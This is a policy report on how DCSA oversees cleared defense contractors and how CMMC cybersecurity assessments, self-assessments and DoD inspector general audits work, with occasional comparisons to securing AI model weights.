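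Suspicious contact reports are valuable because DCSA can combine them. When a company reports an odd inquiry about infrared lenses, DCSA may see that five lens makers received the same inquiry that month. In 2023, DCSA identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved illicit foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology. Electronics, software, and command and communications technology together accounted for 36 percent of the reports. During a review, DCSA's inspectors can use this knowledge, which a private auditor would find hard to match.

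DCSA and the companies also both struggle with the reporting duties. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve an update to a company's record, such as a change of ownership, and that the reporting system accepts only one change at a time. In March 2026, an industry representative asked DCSA for a longer deadline on one type of mandatory report, according to a meeting record from the Information Security Oversight Office (2026), the National Archives office that oversees policy for the program.

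### Authorizing classified computers

Each computer system needs its own authorization before it can process classified information. The company's information system security manager first prepares a package documenting the system's security controls. DCSA's information system security professionals review the package and assess whether the controls are adequate. A government official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the company may put classified information on the system but must keep monitoring the controls. DCSA's security professionals examine the system again during later security reviews.

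DCSA's approval of individual systems is the part of its work closest to what protecting model weights would require, because officials judge whether a system is fit to hold sensitive files before the files are put on it. A security review happens afterwards, when any damage may already have occurred.

The work requires scarce specialists, and DCSA wastes some of their time. They document their assessments in one database and usually have to retype the information into DCSA's main industrial security system, because the two do not connect reliably. DCSA itself says the poor connection doubles or triples their work.

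### How many reviews DCSA completes

DCSA has long been short of inspectors. Its predecessor, the Defense Security Service, monitored more than 12,000 facilities when GAO audited it for *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), and could not review them all. The agency was piloting a new approach in which intelligence agencies would identify the most pressing threats and contractors would try to counter them, but GAO found that it had not worked out who would do what. Nextgov's *Agency That Vets Pentagon Contractors' Security Isn't Keeping Up With the Threat* (2018) reported GAO's warning that, until it did, it would be hard to tell whether the new approach protected classified information. The agency has since carried out the report's one recommendation, but it is still short of inspectors.

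| Fiscal year | Reviews completed | Field staff | Spending on industrial security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 49 | 319 | $109.4 million |
| 2022 | 2,775 | 310 | $103.7 million |
| 2023 | 3,618 | 294 | $102.8 million |
| 2024 | 4,692 | 293 | $139.0 million |
| 2025 | 4,634 | 329 | $163.2 million |

DCSA attributes the low numbers in 2021 and 2022 to the pandemic, when it monitored companies remotely. The later numbers do not follow staffing closely. Reviews rose by 30 percent between 2023 and 2024 with almost the same field staff, then fell slightly in 2025 when the field staff grew by 12 percent. New inspectors need training, which may explain part of this, and the reviews may have changed in length or difficulty. The number of completed reviews is therefore only a rough guide to how much inspecting DCSA does. Some of the extra money also went to developing a new data system rather than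 to inspectors.

In fiscal year 2023, DoD's schedule required reviews at 9,611 of the 12,519 facilities. DCSA completed 3,618 of them, or 38 percent. This fits GAO's statement in April 2026 that DCSA conducts less than 40 percent of its required inspections. If the requirement had stayed at 9,611, DCSA's 2025 reviews would have met 48 percent of it. At the 2025 rate, DCSA would need about 2.7 years to visit every facility once.

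Delays in reviews appear to make security worse. DCSA officials told GAO that for every year a review is late, they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities. This figure supports DCSA's case for more staff, so the agency has an interest in it. Still, it is plausible that vulnerabilities increase with delay, and participants in 10 of the 12 focus groups said much the same. One inspector described good programs that collapsed within a year because the security staff had changed.

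DCSA chooses which facilities to visit using a tool called Safeguard, which gives each facility a risk score based on 17 indicators. Inspectors also give priority to sites that work on critical technologies. Under DCSA's 2024 guidance, key risks include Secret facilities that haven't been reviewed for more than three years and facilities with foreign ownership, control or influence that haven't been reviewed for more than 18 months. Both thresholds are longer than the official interval between reviews, which is 12 months.

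Lower-risk facilities get much less attention. In 2019 DCSA set up a national center to oversee facilities whose staff see classified material only at other sites. The center now oversees about 5,000 of them, 40 percent of the total. In June 2025 it had 11 government employees and 47 contract staff. Participants in all 12 focus groups criticized it, and one said every facility his office had taken back from the center was "a mess". The center's managers said they were understaffed and kept getting new tasks without new resources.

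DCSA nevertheless plans to rely on the center more. It wants the center to do between 800 and 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal year 2026, up from 100 in 2025, with eight people on loan from the regions. If it succeeds, the annual total of reviews will rise sharply, but a larger share will be remote, the kind field staff trust least. DCSA is also testing Operation Torch, which would give contract personnel more of the tasks in a security review.

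In June 2023, DCSA told DoD that it had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared companies, and it recommended adding 436 people, more than its entire field staff at the time. By September 2025, the Under Secretary of Defense's office responsible for DCSA had adopted none of the agency's options. Officials there said the request lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. They were considering reviewing companies less often or giving some of the work to the Army, Navy and Air Force.

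DoD sent GAO a corrective plan in August 2026. The department has reassigned some DCSA personnel to industrial security and intends to revise the review schedule according to risk. A full plan to address the staff shortage is due by the end of September 2027. A schedule that required fewer reviews would raise the percentage of required reviews that DCSA completes, even if it visited no additional sites.

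### The value of a government inspector

Working for the government gives DCSA's inspectors several advantages. They can ask counterintelligence colleagues what foreign intelligence services are after, they have a legal right to look anywhere on the premises, and the company they inspect does not pay them. DCSA can also stop the company from getting new classified work.

DCSA's inspectors are not entirely detached from the companies they inspect. DCSA describes the review as a collaboration, and its 2024 briefing on ratings quotes its director at the time: "We are all on the same team and share the same goals." Much of the contact is advice. One inspector told GAO that the vast majority of his visits to companies were not security reviews, and that he really managed risk during these other visits. A friendly relationship probably encourages companies to report problems early, but it could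 also make an inspector reluctant to give a poor rating. Because 99 percent of facilities are in general conformity, the published results don't show which effect is stronger.

More unannounced visits would help test whether companies behave the same way when they aren't expecting inspectors. DCSA already has the authority to make these visits, but it would have to decide which announced reviews to give up in exchange.

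Nobody has shown how much the inspections reduce the loss of secrets. GAO recommended years ago that the agency regularly analyze its information to find out whether its oversight reduces the risk of compromise. In the 2026 audit, officials at the national center said they could count outputs such as monitoring alerts but found it difficult to measure results. DCSA headquarters briefs companies on common failings but produces no annual report on trends. To see trends, field staff have to export data and work around the system. The replacement system, which DCSA expects to cost about $163 million to develop, should make such analysis easier, but its last part is not due until fiscal year 2028.

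## How a CMMC assessment works

DCSA's inspectors judge how well a company runs its security program. CMMC assessors have the narrower job of checking a particular set of computer systems against a fixed list of requirements. DCSA's rating method adds points for good practice, whereas a company in a CMMC Level 2 assessment starts with the full 110 points and loses some for each requirement it fails.

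### The levels and their standards

Level 1 has 15 basic requirements, such as limiting access to authorized users, protecting against malicious software and escorting visitors. The company assesses itself every year and reports only whether it passed. To pass, it must meet all 15 requirements and cannot finish the work later.

At Level 2, companies that handle controlled unclassified information (CUI) either assess themselves or hire a CMMC third-party assessment organization (C3PAO), depending on the contract. Level 2 has 110 requirements in 14 families, including access control, incident response and physical protection.

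Level 3 adds 24 of the 35 requirements in a second standard, NIST SP 800-172, which NIST wrote to counter "advanced persistent threats", skilled and well-funded attackers who keep trying for a long time. The company must run a security operations center around the clock, have a response team that can deploy within 24 hours, and search its networks for intruders who got past its defenses. Unlike Level 2, Level 3 also requires penetration testing, in which experts try to break in with the company's permission, at least once a year.

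A company cannot apply for Level 3 until a C3PAO has confirmed that it meets all 110 Level 2 requirements. DoD's own team, DIBCAC, then assesses the 24 additional Level 3 requirements. DIBCAC may also recheck any Level 2 requirement and can stop the assessment if it finds a failure the C3PAO missed. Unless DoD asks for more, a Level 3 company's subcontractors may need only a Level 2 certificate, even if they handle CUI for the same contract.

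The CMMC rule in the Federal Register specifies the exact edition of each standard, as the table shows. "Conditional status" lets a company win contracts while it fixes a few remaining problems.

| Level | Requirements | Assessment procedures | Full score | Lowest score for conditional status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal Acquisition Regulation clause 52.204-21 | SP 800-171A, June 2018 | Pass or fail | Not available |
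| 2 | SP 800-171 Revision 2, February 2020, with updates to January 2021 | SP 800-171A, June 2018 | 110 | 88 |
| 3 | SP 800-172, February 2021 | SP 800-171A and SP 800-172A, March 2022 | 24 | 20 |

Some of these editions are out of date. NIST's *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information and Organizations* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) replaced the 2018 assessment procedures. CMMC assessors still use the old procedures, because a new NIST edition doesn't bind contractors until DoD amends its rule. DoD is also keeping Revision 2 for the checks it still makes while it reconsiders the program, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This gives companies a stable target, but they can pass by meeting requirements that NIST has since tightened.

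### Drawing the boundary

Suppose Tamarack Sensors, the invented camera maker, also builds an unclassified camera housing for the Navy. The drawings are CUI, and the contract requires a Level 2 certificate from a C3PAO. Tamarack must first define the assessment's scope by sorting its equipment into five categories.

| Category | Example at Tamarack | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| CUI assets, which process, store or transmit CUI | The file server with the drawings, the engineers' workstations | Checks all 110 requirements |
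| Security protection assets | The firewall, the system that collects security logs | Checks the requirements relevant to the protection they provide |
| Contractor risk managed assets, which could handle CUI but which company policy keeps free of it | Office computers on the same network | Reads the security plan, and makes a limited check if something raises doubts |
| Specialized assets, which can handle CUI but which the company cannot fully secure | A computer-controlled milling machine | Reads the security plan |
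| Out-of-scope assets, which cannot handle CUI and do not protect it | Payroll computers on a separate network | Nothing |

Keeping the first category small reduces Tamarack's work before the assessment and gives an attacker fewer places to find the drawings. The risk managed category is harder to defend on security grounds. Tamarack doesn't have to separate its office computers from the machines that hold CUI, and any limited check must not materially increase the assessment's length or cost. An intruder who took over an office computer might be able to reach the file server from it, although the requirements on the server should make this harder.

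Factory machines also get little attention at Level 2. Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, told a conference in September 2026 that CMMC did not address how to make a manufacturing line resilient to cyberattack, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. At Level 3, DIBCAC assesses both factory machines and risk managed computers against all 24 additional requirements.

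The boundary may extend to other companies. If Tamarack stores the drawings with a cloud provider, the provider must meet the Moderate standard of FedRAMP (the government's program for approving cloud services) or an equivalent standard. Tamarack's equipment that connects to the cloud remains in scope. If an outside firm that isn't a cloud provider handles the drawings, the C3PAO assesses that firm's services along with Tamarack's systems.

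One exception lets an engineer view CUI on an out-of-scope laptop. The laptop must act only as a screen, keyboard and mouse for a computer inside the boundary, with no ability to process, store or transmit anything else. This can spare a company from securing hundreds of laptops, though malicious software on one might still record the screen.

A company can draw a tight boundary only if it knows which of its information is CUI, and the government often marks CUI badly. Small contractors told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that inconsistent marking can make a company secure a whole package of data when only a small part needs protection. In MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, the co-owner of Win-Tech, a precision manufacturer in Georgia, says the company cannot simply cut the sensitive parts out of a drawing before sending it to a heat-treatment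 shop, because the shop would lose details it needs.

An AI lab might have trouble drawing a small boundary around its weights, because they have to be on every cluster of machines that serves customers.

### The security plan and the evidence

Tamarack next writes a system security plan, which describes the systems inside the boundary, their connections to other systems, and how the company meets each requirement. Without an up-to-date plan, the C3PAO cannot complete the assessment, so the company gets no score.

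The assessors then compare the plan with what they find, following the NIST procedures in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2018). The procedures divide the 110 requirements into 320 assessment objectives, each a short statement that must be true of the company. If any objective is false, the company fails the whole requirement it belongs to. DoD's *CMMC Assessment Guide Level 2* (2024) offers further guidance but has no legal force.

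Assessors can examine documents and settings, interview staff and test security measures. The evidence must be final, so draft policies and working notes do not count.

Take multifactor authentication, which requires a user to prove their identity in two different ways, such as a password plus a code from a device they carry. The Revision 2 wording, which STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* reproduces, requires it for "privileged" accounts, which have administrator powers, and for ordinary accounts when the user connects over a network. The requirement has four objectives:

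- The company has identified its privileged accounts.
- It uses multifactor authentication when someone logs in to a privileged account directly at the machine.
- It uses multifactor authentication when someone logs in to a privileged account over a network.
- It uses multifactor authentication when someone logs in to an ordinary account over a network.

At Tamarack, an assessor might begin by asking for the list of accounts and checking which ones can change system settings. An administrator account missing from Tamarack's list of privileged accounts would be a problem for the first objective. The assessor could then read the authentication policy and the security plan, look at the settings that enforce the second factor, and check some recent log-ins in the audit records. In an interview, an administrator might explain what happens when an engineer loses the device, and whether anyone can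 switch off the second factor in the meantime. As a test, the assessor could watch an engineer and an administrator log in, and have each try with only a password.

This is much better evidence than a policy document. An account without multi-factor authentication would probably show up in the settings or log-in records, if the assessor looked at the right ones. But the assessor is checking whether Tamarack has the measure, and a skilled attacker may be able to get around a measure that is present and working. *Multi-Factor Authentication*, a guide from ND-ISAC, an industry body through which defense companies share information on cyber threats, warns that some forms are more secure than others. It recommends those that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks the user into giving away the code. CMMC doesn't require a phishing-resistant form.

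Revision 2 also doesn't require multifactor authentication when a user logs in to an ordinary account at the machine itself. CSF Tools' *Multi-Factor Authentication* shows that NIST dropped these distinctions in Revision 3, which requires multifactor authentication for access to all privileged and ordinary accounts. Tamarack could pass a CMMC assessment without closing this gap.

### Scoring

The assessor marks each requirement "met", "not met" or "not applicable", and "not applicable" counts as met. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* deducts five points for each unmet requirement if the failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or theft of CUI, three if the effect is specific and confined, and one if it is limited or indirect.

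For example, a contractor loses five points for failing to restrict a system to authorized users, three for giving staff more access than their jobs need, and one for failing to limit unsuccessful log-in attempts.

The rule assigns five points to 42 requirements, three points to 14 and one point to 51. Two more are worth three or five points. For multifactor authentication, a company loses three points if only its remote and privileged users have it, and five if nobody does. For encryption, it loses three if it encrypts CUI with a product that the government has not validated, and five if it does not encrypt CUI at all. The remaining requirement, the security plan, has no point value because a company without one does not get a score.

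The rule doesn't state the lowest possible score, but these numbers put it at −203. A company that had a plan and failed everything else would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points from the maximum of 110. DoD took this scale from a method it first published in June 2020 for the older contract rules, according to the law firm McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*. Contractors therefore had years of practice at scoring themselves before CMMC reached their contracts.

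A company gets no credit for partial work, except on the two requirements with a reduced penalty. A company that has trained most of its staff can lose the same five points as one that has trained nobody. The score therefore reflects the number and importance of the requirements a company failed, but not how badly it failed them.

A company can also get a perfect score without having everything in place. The assessor counts a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency", a problem that arose after the company put the measure in place, if the company's plan shows progress on a fix. For example, encryption software may need a security patch when the government has validated only the unpatched version. The assessor also accepts "enduring exceptions", such as test equipment that the company cannot feasibly make compliant, if the security plan describes them. These allowances seem sensible,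 because otherwise a company might delay an urgent patch to protect its score, but they leave more to the assessor's judgement.

### Conditional status

A company with 110 points gets final status. With a lower score it can still get conditional status, but only if it satisfies three conditions:

- Its score is at least 80 percent of 110, which is 88.
- Every requirement still open is worth one point. The sole exception is encryption with an unvalidated product, which costs three.
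- None of the open requirements is on a list of six that the rule excludes: the security plan, control of external connections, control of what the company posts publicly, escorting visitors, keeping logs of physical access, and managing devices such as keys and badges.

Apart from the security plan, the excluded items all come from Level 1. The other Level 1 requirements are worth three or five points at Level 2, so a company cannot leave any of them open either. Conditional status is therefore available only to companies that have a security plan and already meet every Level 1 requirement.

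Suppose the C3PAO finds that Tamarack has failed four five-point requirements, three three-point requirements and six one-point requirements. Tamarack loses 20 + 9 + 6 = 35 points and scores 75. This is below 88, so it gets no status and cannot win the contract. Any one of the five-point failures would have blocked it, whatever the total. If Tamarack fixed the seven larger failures, its score would rise to 104, and it could get conditional status if the rule permits the six that remained.

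Now suppose Tamarack fails only ten one-point requirements, none of them on the excluded list. It scores 100, or 91 percent, and gets conditional status. A competitor that failed a single five-point requirement would score 105 but get no status. Because a company can qualify with a lower score than one that doesn't, a buyer or regulator needs to know the status as well as the score.

Tamarack must write a plan of action for its ten open items and close them all within 180 days. A C3PAO then checks only those items, though a company that assessed itself checks its own fixes. If Tamarack misses the deadline, its status expires, the government can use ordinary contractual remedies, and Tamarack becomes ineligible for new contracts that require the certificate. During those 180 days, Tamarack may hold CUI on systems with known weaknesses. DoD accepts that risk, presumably because none of the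 weaknesses is serious by DoD's own measure.

A company that fails a requirement can try to reverse the finding by offering more evidence during the assessment or in the ten business days afterwards, provided that the C3PAO has not yet delivered its report and that doing so does not weaken a requirement the company has already met.

### The certificate and the years after it

The C3PAO enters its results in a DoD database, which sends them to the Supplier Performance Risk System. DoD receives the finding on every objective, the assessors' names and the version of the security plan they used. A company that assesses itself works through the same objectives but sends DoD mainly the date, the scope, the total score and whether it has a plan of action. DoD could not tell from this information which requirements a company that scored itself 104 had failed.

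Tamarack keeps the evidence for six years. It also calculates a hash of each file, a short string of characters that would change if anyone altered the file, and the C3PAO sends the hashes to DoD. If DoD investigates later, it can tell whether Tamarack has changed the evidence since the assessment, without storing the sensitive documents itself. A frontier lab that doesn't want to give a regulator a detailed account of its defenses might find a similar arrangement easier to accept.

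The certificate covers the systems inside the boundary, and a company may have several certificates for different systems, so "Tamarack is certified" could mean only that one small network passed. Under the 2025 contracting rule in the Federal Register, DoD gives each assessment its own ten-character identifier.

A Level 2 certificate lasts three years. If a company first receives conditional status, the three years start on the date of that status, so one that takes the full 180 days to close its open items has final status for only about two and a half years.

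Tamarack's senior official must affirm that the company has met the requirements and will continue to meet them. The official does this after each assessment, once the company has closed any open items, and every year. The yearly affirmation is the only routine check between assessments, and nobody outside the company has to verify it. If Tamarack replaced half its network in the second year, DoD would depend on the official to notice whether the network still met the requirements. At the September conference, Davies said that compliance is a check at one point in time and does not amount to security.

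DoD can reassess a company before its next scheduled assessment if it has a reason to. The CMMC program office can investigate after a report from a C3PAO, The Cyber AB or anyone else who knows how the company handles security, and it can send DIBCAC to assess the company. DIBCAC's findings override the company's existing CMMC status. This gives companies some reason to be careful between scheduled assessments, even if DIBCAC will never visit most of them.

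### The planned rollout

DoD planned to add CMMC requirements to its contracts in four phases, each starting a year after the last. In every phase, it exempted contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf products.

| Phase | Planned start | What DoD intended to require |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 10, 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, with C3PAO certificates at DoD's discretion |
| 2 | November 10, 2026 | C3PAO certificates for applicable new contracts, with Level 3 at DoD's discretion |
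| 3 | November 10, 2027 | C3PAO certificates also before DoD extended contracts awarded since Phase 1 began, and Level 3 for all applicable new contracts |
| 4 | November 10, 2028 | The full requirements in all applicable contracts, including extensions of those that predate CMMC |

Phase 1 began on schedule, but most companies with CUI still assessed themselves. Phase 2 would have changed that, but DoD suspended it in July 2026, four months before it was due to start. Companies must still assess themselves against the 110 requirements. DoD still makes some checks of its own, but for now the government's knowledge of most contractors' security depends on how accurately they score themselves.

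## What goes wrong when contractors assess themselves

Two audits by DoD's inspector general, which together tested the networks of 19 companies, are the best evidence of how well contractors protect CUI when DoD does not verify their claims.

### How self-assessment works

Contractors' basic security duties come from DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in DoD's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. According to Hogan Lovells' *OIG report is critical of information security at academic and research contractors*, contractors must protect the CUI they hold, report cyber incidents within 72 hours, send DoD any malicious software they isolate, and help DoD assess the damage.

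For the first few years, DoD did little to check contractors' compliance. In September 2017, its purchasing policy office stated that the clause did not require the government to monitor compliance, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). A Navy lawyer told the auditors that one company's own certification was sufficient oversight. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two companies complied fully because they had written security plans. The Army Corps of Engineers' representative on another contract was unfamiliar with the clause.

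After that audit, DoD began requiring companies that handled CUI to have a current score in its Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). The requirement applied to new contracts after November 30, 2020. Each company calculated its own score on the 110-point scale that CMMC later adopted. DoD set no general passing mark, so a company could in principle report a poor score and still win the work. Phase 1 of CMMC, which remains in force, added a minimum score and a yearly affirmation by a senior official.

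DoD can check a score in two ways. In a "medium" assessment, officials read the company's security plan. In a "high" assessment, DIBCAC does a full review, on site or by video. CSIS expects "select government spot-checks" to continue during the suspension.

DoD also depends on companies to notice and report break-ins. From March 2015 to June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents. This seems low, since DoD had more than 12,000 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, although many of them held no CUI. In the 2019 audit, the inspector general tested the networks of nine companies and found that three did not properly produce or review system activity logs, so they could easily have missed an intruder.

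### The 2019 audit

The Secretary of Defense requested this audit in June 2018. The auditors asked DoD's contracting offices which contracts required companies to keep CUI on their own networks, shuffled the lists, and selected 26 contractors from across DoD's agencies. Seventeen of the 26 were unsuitable because the contract had expired, it involved no CUI, or the CUI stayed on government systems. DoD evidently did not know which companies held its CUI, so it was unlikely to know whether they were protecting it.

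The auditors assessed the other nine and added a company from an earlier audit. One of the ten used government equipment, so they tested nine companies' networks. They interviewed staff and examined log-in settings and physical security. Where a company scanned its network for known weaknesses, they compared scans from different months to see what it had fixed. They tested selected security measures rather than all 110 requirements.

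All nine companies had gaps in multifactor authentication when the auditors began, and two closed them during the audit. The standard plainly requires multifactor authentication, and under CMMC's scoring rule a company that does not fully meet the requirement cannot get even conditional status.

At a company the auditors called Contractor G, a July 2018 scan found 638 known weaknesses. By September, 432 of them remained, including 37 rated critical and 333 rated high. One had been public since December 2015. An official there said that keeping a full list of unfixed weaknesses would take too much effort. Contractor H had set up only 18 of its more than 200 devices to produce activity reports.

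Some of the other findings are debatable. The auditors faulted seven companies for short passwords, measuring them against DoD's own minimum of 15 characters. The NIST standard sets no minimum, and the office of DoD's chief information officer rejected a recommendation to impose one on contractors. The auditors also listed account lockout as a weakness at eight companies, though they accepted that several of the eight had met the intent of the requirement on failed log-ins.

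The auditors called their sample "nonstatistical", so the results can't be projected onto all contractors. It also leaned toward large companies. The nine sampled contractors held 3,374 DoD contracts, or about 375 each, while the average across all 12,075 contractors was four. Small suppliers may do worse because they have fewer security staff, but they also have simpler networks, and the audit can't show which matters more.

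### The 2022 audit of research contractors

The second audit covered universities, non-profit institutes and companies that do military research, according to its project manager's interview in Federal News Network's *University researchers don’t do a good job of protecting military information*. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) started with 15 of 15,187 research contracts. The auditors dropped five because the contractor held no CUI, the contract had ended, or they had recently assessed the same contractor. Because of the pandemic, they examined the other ten remotely, watching over shared screens as the contractors' staff logged in and opened their network settings.

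The auditors found at least one weakness at each of the ten companies. CSIS describes all ten as violating the NIST standards, as the auditors concluded, but the companies differed a great deal. Four had only one weakness each. At three of those four, the weakness involved either removable media, such as USB drives, or the monitoring of buildings. DoD officials disputed what the standard requires on both points. If the auditors were wrong about both, seven of the ten companies would still have had a weakness.

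The table compares the most similar findings from the two audits.

| Weakness | 2019 audit (9 networks) | 2022 audit (10 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Multifactor authentication not fully enforced | 7 | 4 |
| Known weaknesses not found or not fixed in time | 8 | 3 |
| Poor protection of CUI on removable media | 6 | 5 |
| Gaps in physical security | 2 | 2 |

The auditors sampled a different kind of contractor in 2022 and used somewhat different tests, so the lower numbers that year don't show that contractors improved. The second sample was also nonstatistical. Even in a random sample, ten failures out of ten would be consistent with about a quarter of research contractors having no weakness. Both audits predate CMMC, so neither shows how accurately companies have scored themselves since officials began signing yearly affirmations.

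### Reported scores and real security

All ten research contractors had scored themselves, and DoD had not verified eight of the self-assessments. Five contractors had scores above a level redacted in the public version of the audit, yet the auditors found weaknesses at all five.

Three of these five contractors may have reported their high scores honestly. The auditors found one weakness at each, and a company that fails a single requirement can still score at least 105. The other two scores are harder to explain. Contractor I had left known weaknesses unfixed, did not encrypt CUI on its workstations, and had no technical controls on removable media. Contractor F had gaps in multifactor authentication, had no plans for fixing known weaknesses, did not regularly run full virus scans, and left unused accounts open.

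The auditors found that some companies with high scores had poor security, but they did not recalculate any scores, so they did not show how inflated the scores were. DIBCAC could measure the inflation by fully assessing a random sample of companies and comparing each result with the score the company had already posted.

Firms that sell compliance software and consulting also publish surveys of how ready contractors are, but these surveys are weak evidence. The sellers benefit if contractors appear unprepared, and the companies that respond may be unusual, perhaps because they are already looking for help. Respondents are also describing their own compliance, so the surveys have the same flaw as self-assessments, and unlike with a self-assessment, an official usually doesn't sign the answers.

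### Why companies get it wrong

Some companies misread the requirements. Contractor I thought the requirement to control removable media called for a written policy, while the auditors also wanted technical measures to enforce it. The inspector general of the Naval Sea Systems Command, whose contractors were among the ten, did not believe the standard required technical measures. If two DoD offices disagree about a requirement, a company can mark it "met" in good faith and still fail an assessment. CMMC's 320 assessment objectives leave less room for disagreement, but companies still have to interpret them.

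A company can also draw its boundary too narrowly. Contractor I kept CUI in an isolated part of its network and scanned that part only when it saw a need, because it relied on the wider network for protection. The auditors found known weaknesses in the wider network too, including one for which a fix had been available since 2019. Even an accurate score for the isolated part alone could have missed this route in. The 2019 audit found that Contractor H relied on an outside provider to defend its network's outer edge but had no agreement that let it oversee the provider's work.

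Contractors in both audits were often optimistic about their risks. Contractor F's network administrator had turned off logs and alerts for unusual activity because the research project had few users and he trusted them. In 2019, the office manager at Contractor D saw no need for stricter physical security because the company had few visitors. Companies were also optimistic about how soon they would fix problems. Contractor B in the 2022 audit planned to have multifactor authentication in place by August 2021. The DoD Office of Inspector General had recommended that the Navy verify this and several other fixes, and it still listed that recommendation as open in May 2025. The Navy may simply not have sent the paperwork, but nobody had confirmed to the auditors that the work was complete.

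The audits offer little evidence about deliberate misstatement, because the auditors tested systems and did not investigate whether contractors misreported scores on purpose. In SPRS, a company that knowingly inflates its score looks the same as one that has misread a requirement. The inspector general's office had also supported five Justice Department investigations into cybersecurity fraud since 2022, according to a November 2023 report that the National Law Review describes. Investigators pick cases they already find suspicious, so the number doesn't show how common lying is.

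These causes call for different remedies. The threat of a penalty may deter a company from lying and prompt an optimistic one to check its score again. It does little for a company that has misunderstood a requirement, because it believes its score is right. Clearer instructions would help that company, as would an occasional visit from someone who knows how DoD interprets the standard.

### The odds of a check

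Suppose, with round numbers assumed for illustration, that DIBCAC spot-checked 300 of 80,000 self-assessing companies each year. If it chose them at random, each company would have about a 0.4 percent chance of being checked in a given year, and about a 1.1 percent chance over the three years that a self-assessment lasts.

For a company that cares only about money, misreporting pays if the yearly saving exceeds the chance of a check times the loss from getting caught. Suppose Tamarack Sensors, the invented camera maker, could save $60,000 a year by skipping some required measures, and getting caught would cost it $4 million in lost work and repairs. With a 0.375 percent chance of a check each year, its expected loss is $15,000 a year, so cheating leaves it $45,000 ahead. To remove that advantage, DIBCAC would have to make 1,200 checks a year, or the loss would have to rise to $16 million.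 This calculation assumes that a check always exposes the problem, which makes the deterrent look stronger than it is.

DIBCAC could do better by concentrating on the companies with the most sensitive information. If it made all 300 checks among 3,000 such companies, each would have a 10 percent chance of being checked every year, and Tamarack's expected loss would rise to $400,000. But DIBCAC would then never check the other 77,000 companies, so it would need to keep some checks random. Its assessors also have other work, including the Level 3 assessments.

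Random checks would be useful even if they were too rare to deter anyone. With 300 full assessments of randomly chosen companies, DoD could estimate the share of inaccurate scores to within about six percentage points. It would then know whether self-assessment fails occasionally or most of the time, which the inspector general's small samples can't show.

The backstop is the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from a company that knowingly bills it under false pretenses, and lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. On November 3, 2026, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with two related aerospace contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, over claims for payment between January 2018 and October 2024. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged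 that consultants had told the companies in November 2018, and again in September 2024, that they lacked dozens of required controls. Their scores would have been −59 and 21, had they kept the security plans needed to calculate them. The companies did not admit liability, and the government did not allege a specific breach. The case began with a lawsuit by ILC's former director of cybersecurity, who will receive $2.35 million. The head of security at another contractor, MORSECORP, also brought the case that led the company to pay $4.6 million in 2025, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. Such settlements are rare. According to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors*, the Justice Department's fraud section had reached six in 2025 by the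 end of July. They also come late. ILC settled eight years after the consultants' first warning, and a settlement cannot undo any theft of drawings in the meantime.

### The case for self-assessment

Self-assessment is cheap and can cover every contractor at once. A small company avoids the fee for an outside assessor. According to CSIS, DoD estimated that fee at roughly $31,000 for an initial Level 2 assessment. The company's staff also know their systems and can check them whenever something changes, while an outside assessor comes every three years. The posted score and the official's signature leave a dated record that investigators can later compare with what the company knew.

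Many of the weaknesses in the audits were easy to fix. Contractor F in the 2022 audit had a setting that let users log back in with only a password for up to 72 hours, and its administrator corrected it during the audit. Soon after the auditors' virtual visit, Contractor A set its network to disable unused accounts automatically. A careful internal check could have caught both problems. These companies had the list of requirements and had already assessed themselves, but they made the changes only after someone from outside had looked at the settings.

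Self-assessment is probably most useful as an internal tool when nothing depends on the score. Three of the ten research contractors apparently gave themselves lower scores than the five high scorers, when DoD had no passing mark. The auditors found one weakness at Contractor D, which was among the three, and four at the higher-scoring Contractor F. They tested only some of the requirements, so D may have had other problems, but it may also have marked itself more strictly.

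Now that CMMC requires at least 88 points, a company that honestly scores itself at 85 has a strong reason to reconsider a requirement it was unsure about and count it as met. The minimum pushes some companies to improve their security, but it also gives DoD more reason to doubt scores just above 88.

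## The supply and independence of outside assessors

DoD had good reason to doubt contractors' own scores, but its assessment team, DIBCAC, had examined only 357 entities by October 2024, including DoD's largest contractors, according to the introduction to the CMMC rule in the Federal Register (2024). DoD planned to leave most outside Level 2 checks to C3PAOs overseen by The Cyber AB, saying it could not take on the risk or workload of managing the assessors directly.

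The plan could work only if enough people became assessors and if they were strict with the companies that paid them.

### How a person becomes an assessor

An assessor first qualifies as a CMMC Certified Professional by taking approved training and passing exams. Professionals can advise companies or join an assessment team, but only a CMMC Certified Assessor can make the final decisions. To become an assessor, a professional must be a US citizen, complete further training and pass more exams, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025). A lead assessor also needs at least five years of experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing, along with a recognized advanced qualification.

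Professionals and assessors also need a background investigation by DCSA. The Cyber AB (2026) told DoD in August that these investigations take several months and have slowed the supply of assessors. It suggested using commercial background checks instead, because assessors rarely see CUI and contractors' own staff handle it without any such investigation. This is a reasonable point, but an assessor learns the security weaknesses of many defense contractors, which might interest a foreign intelligence service more than a single company's drawings would.

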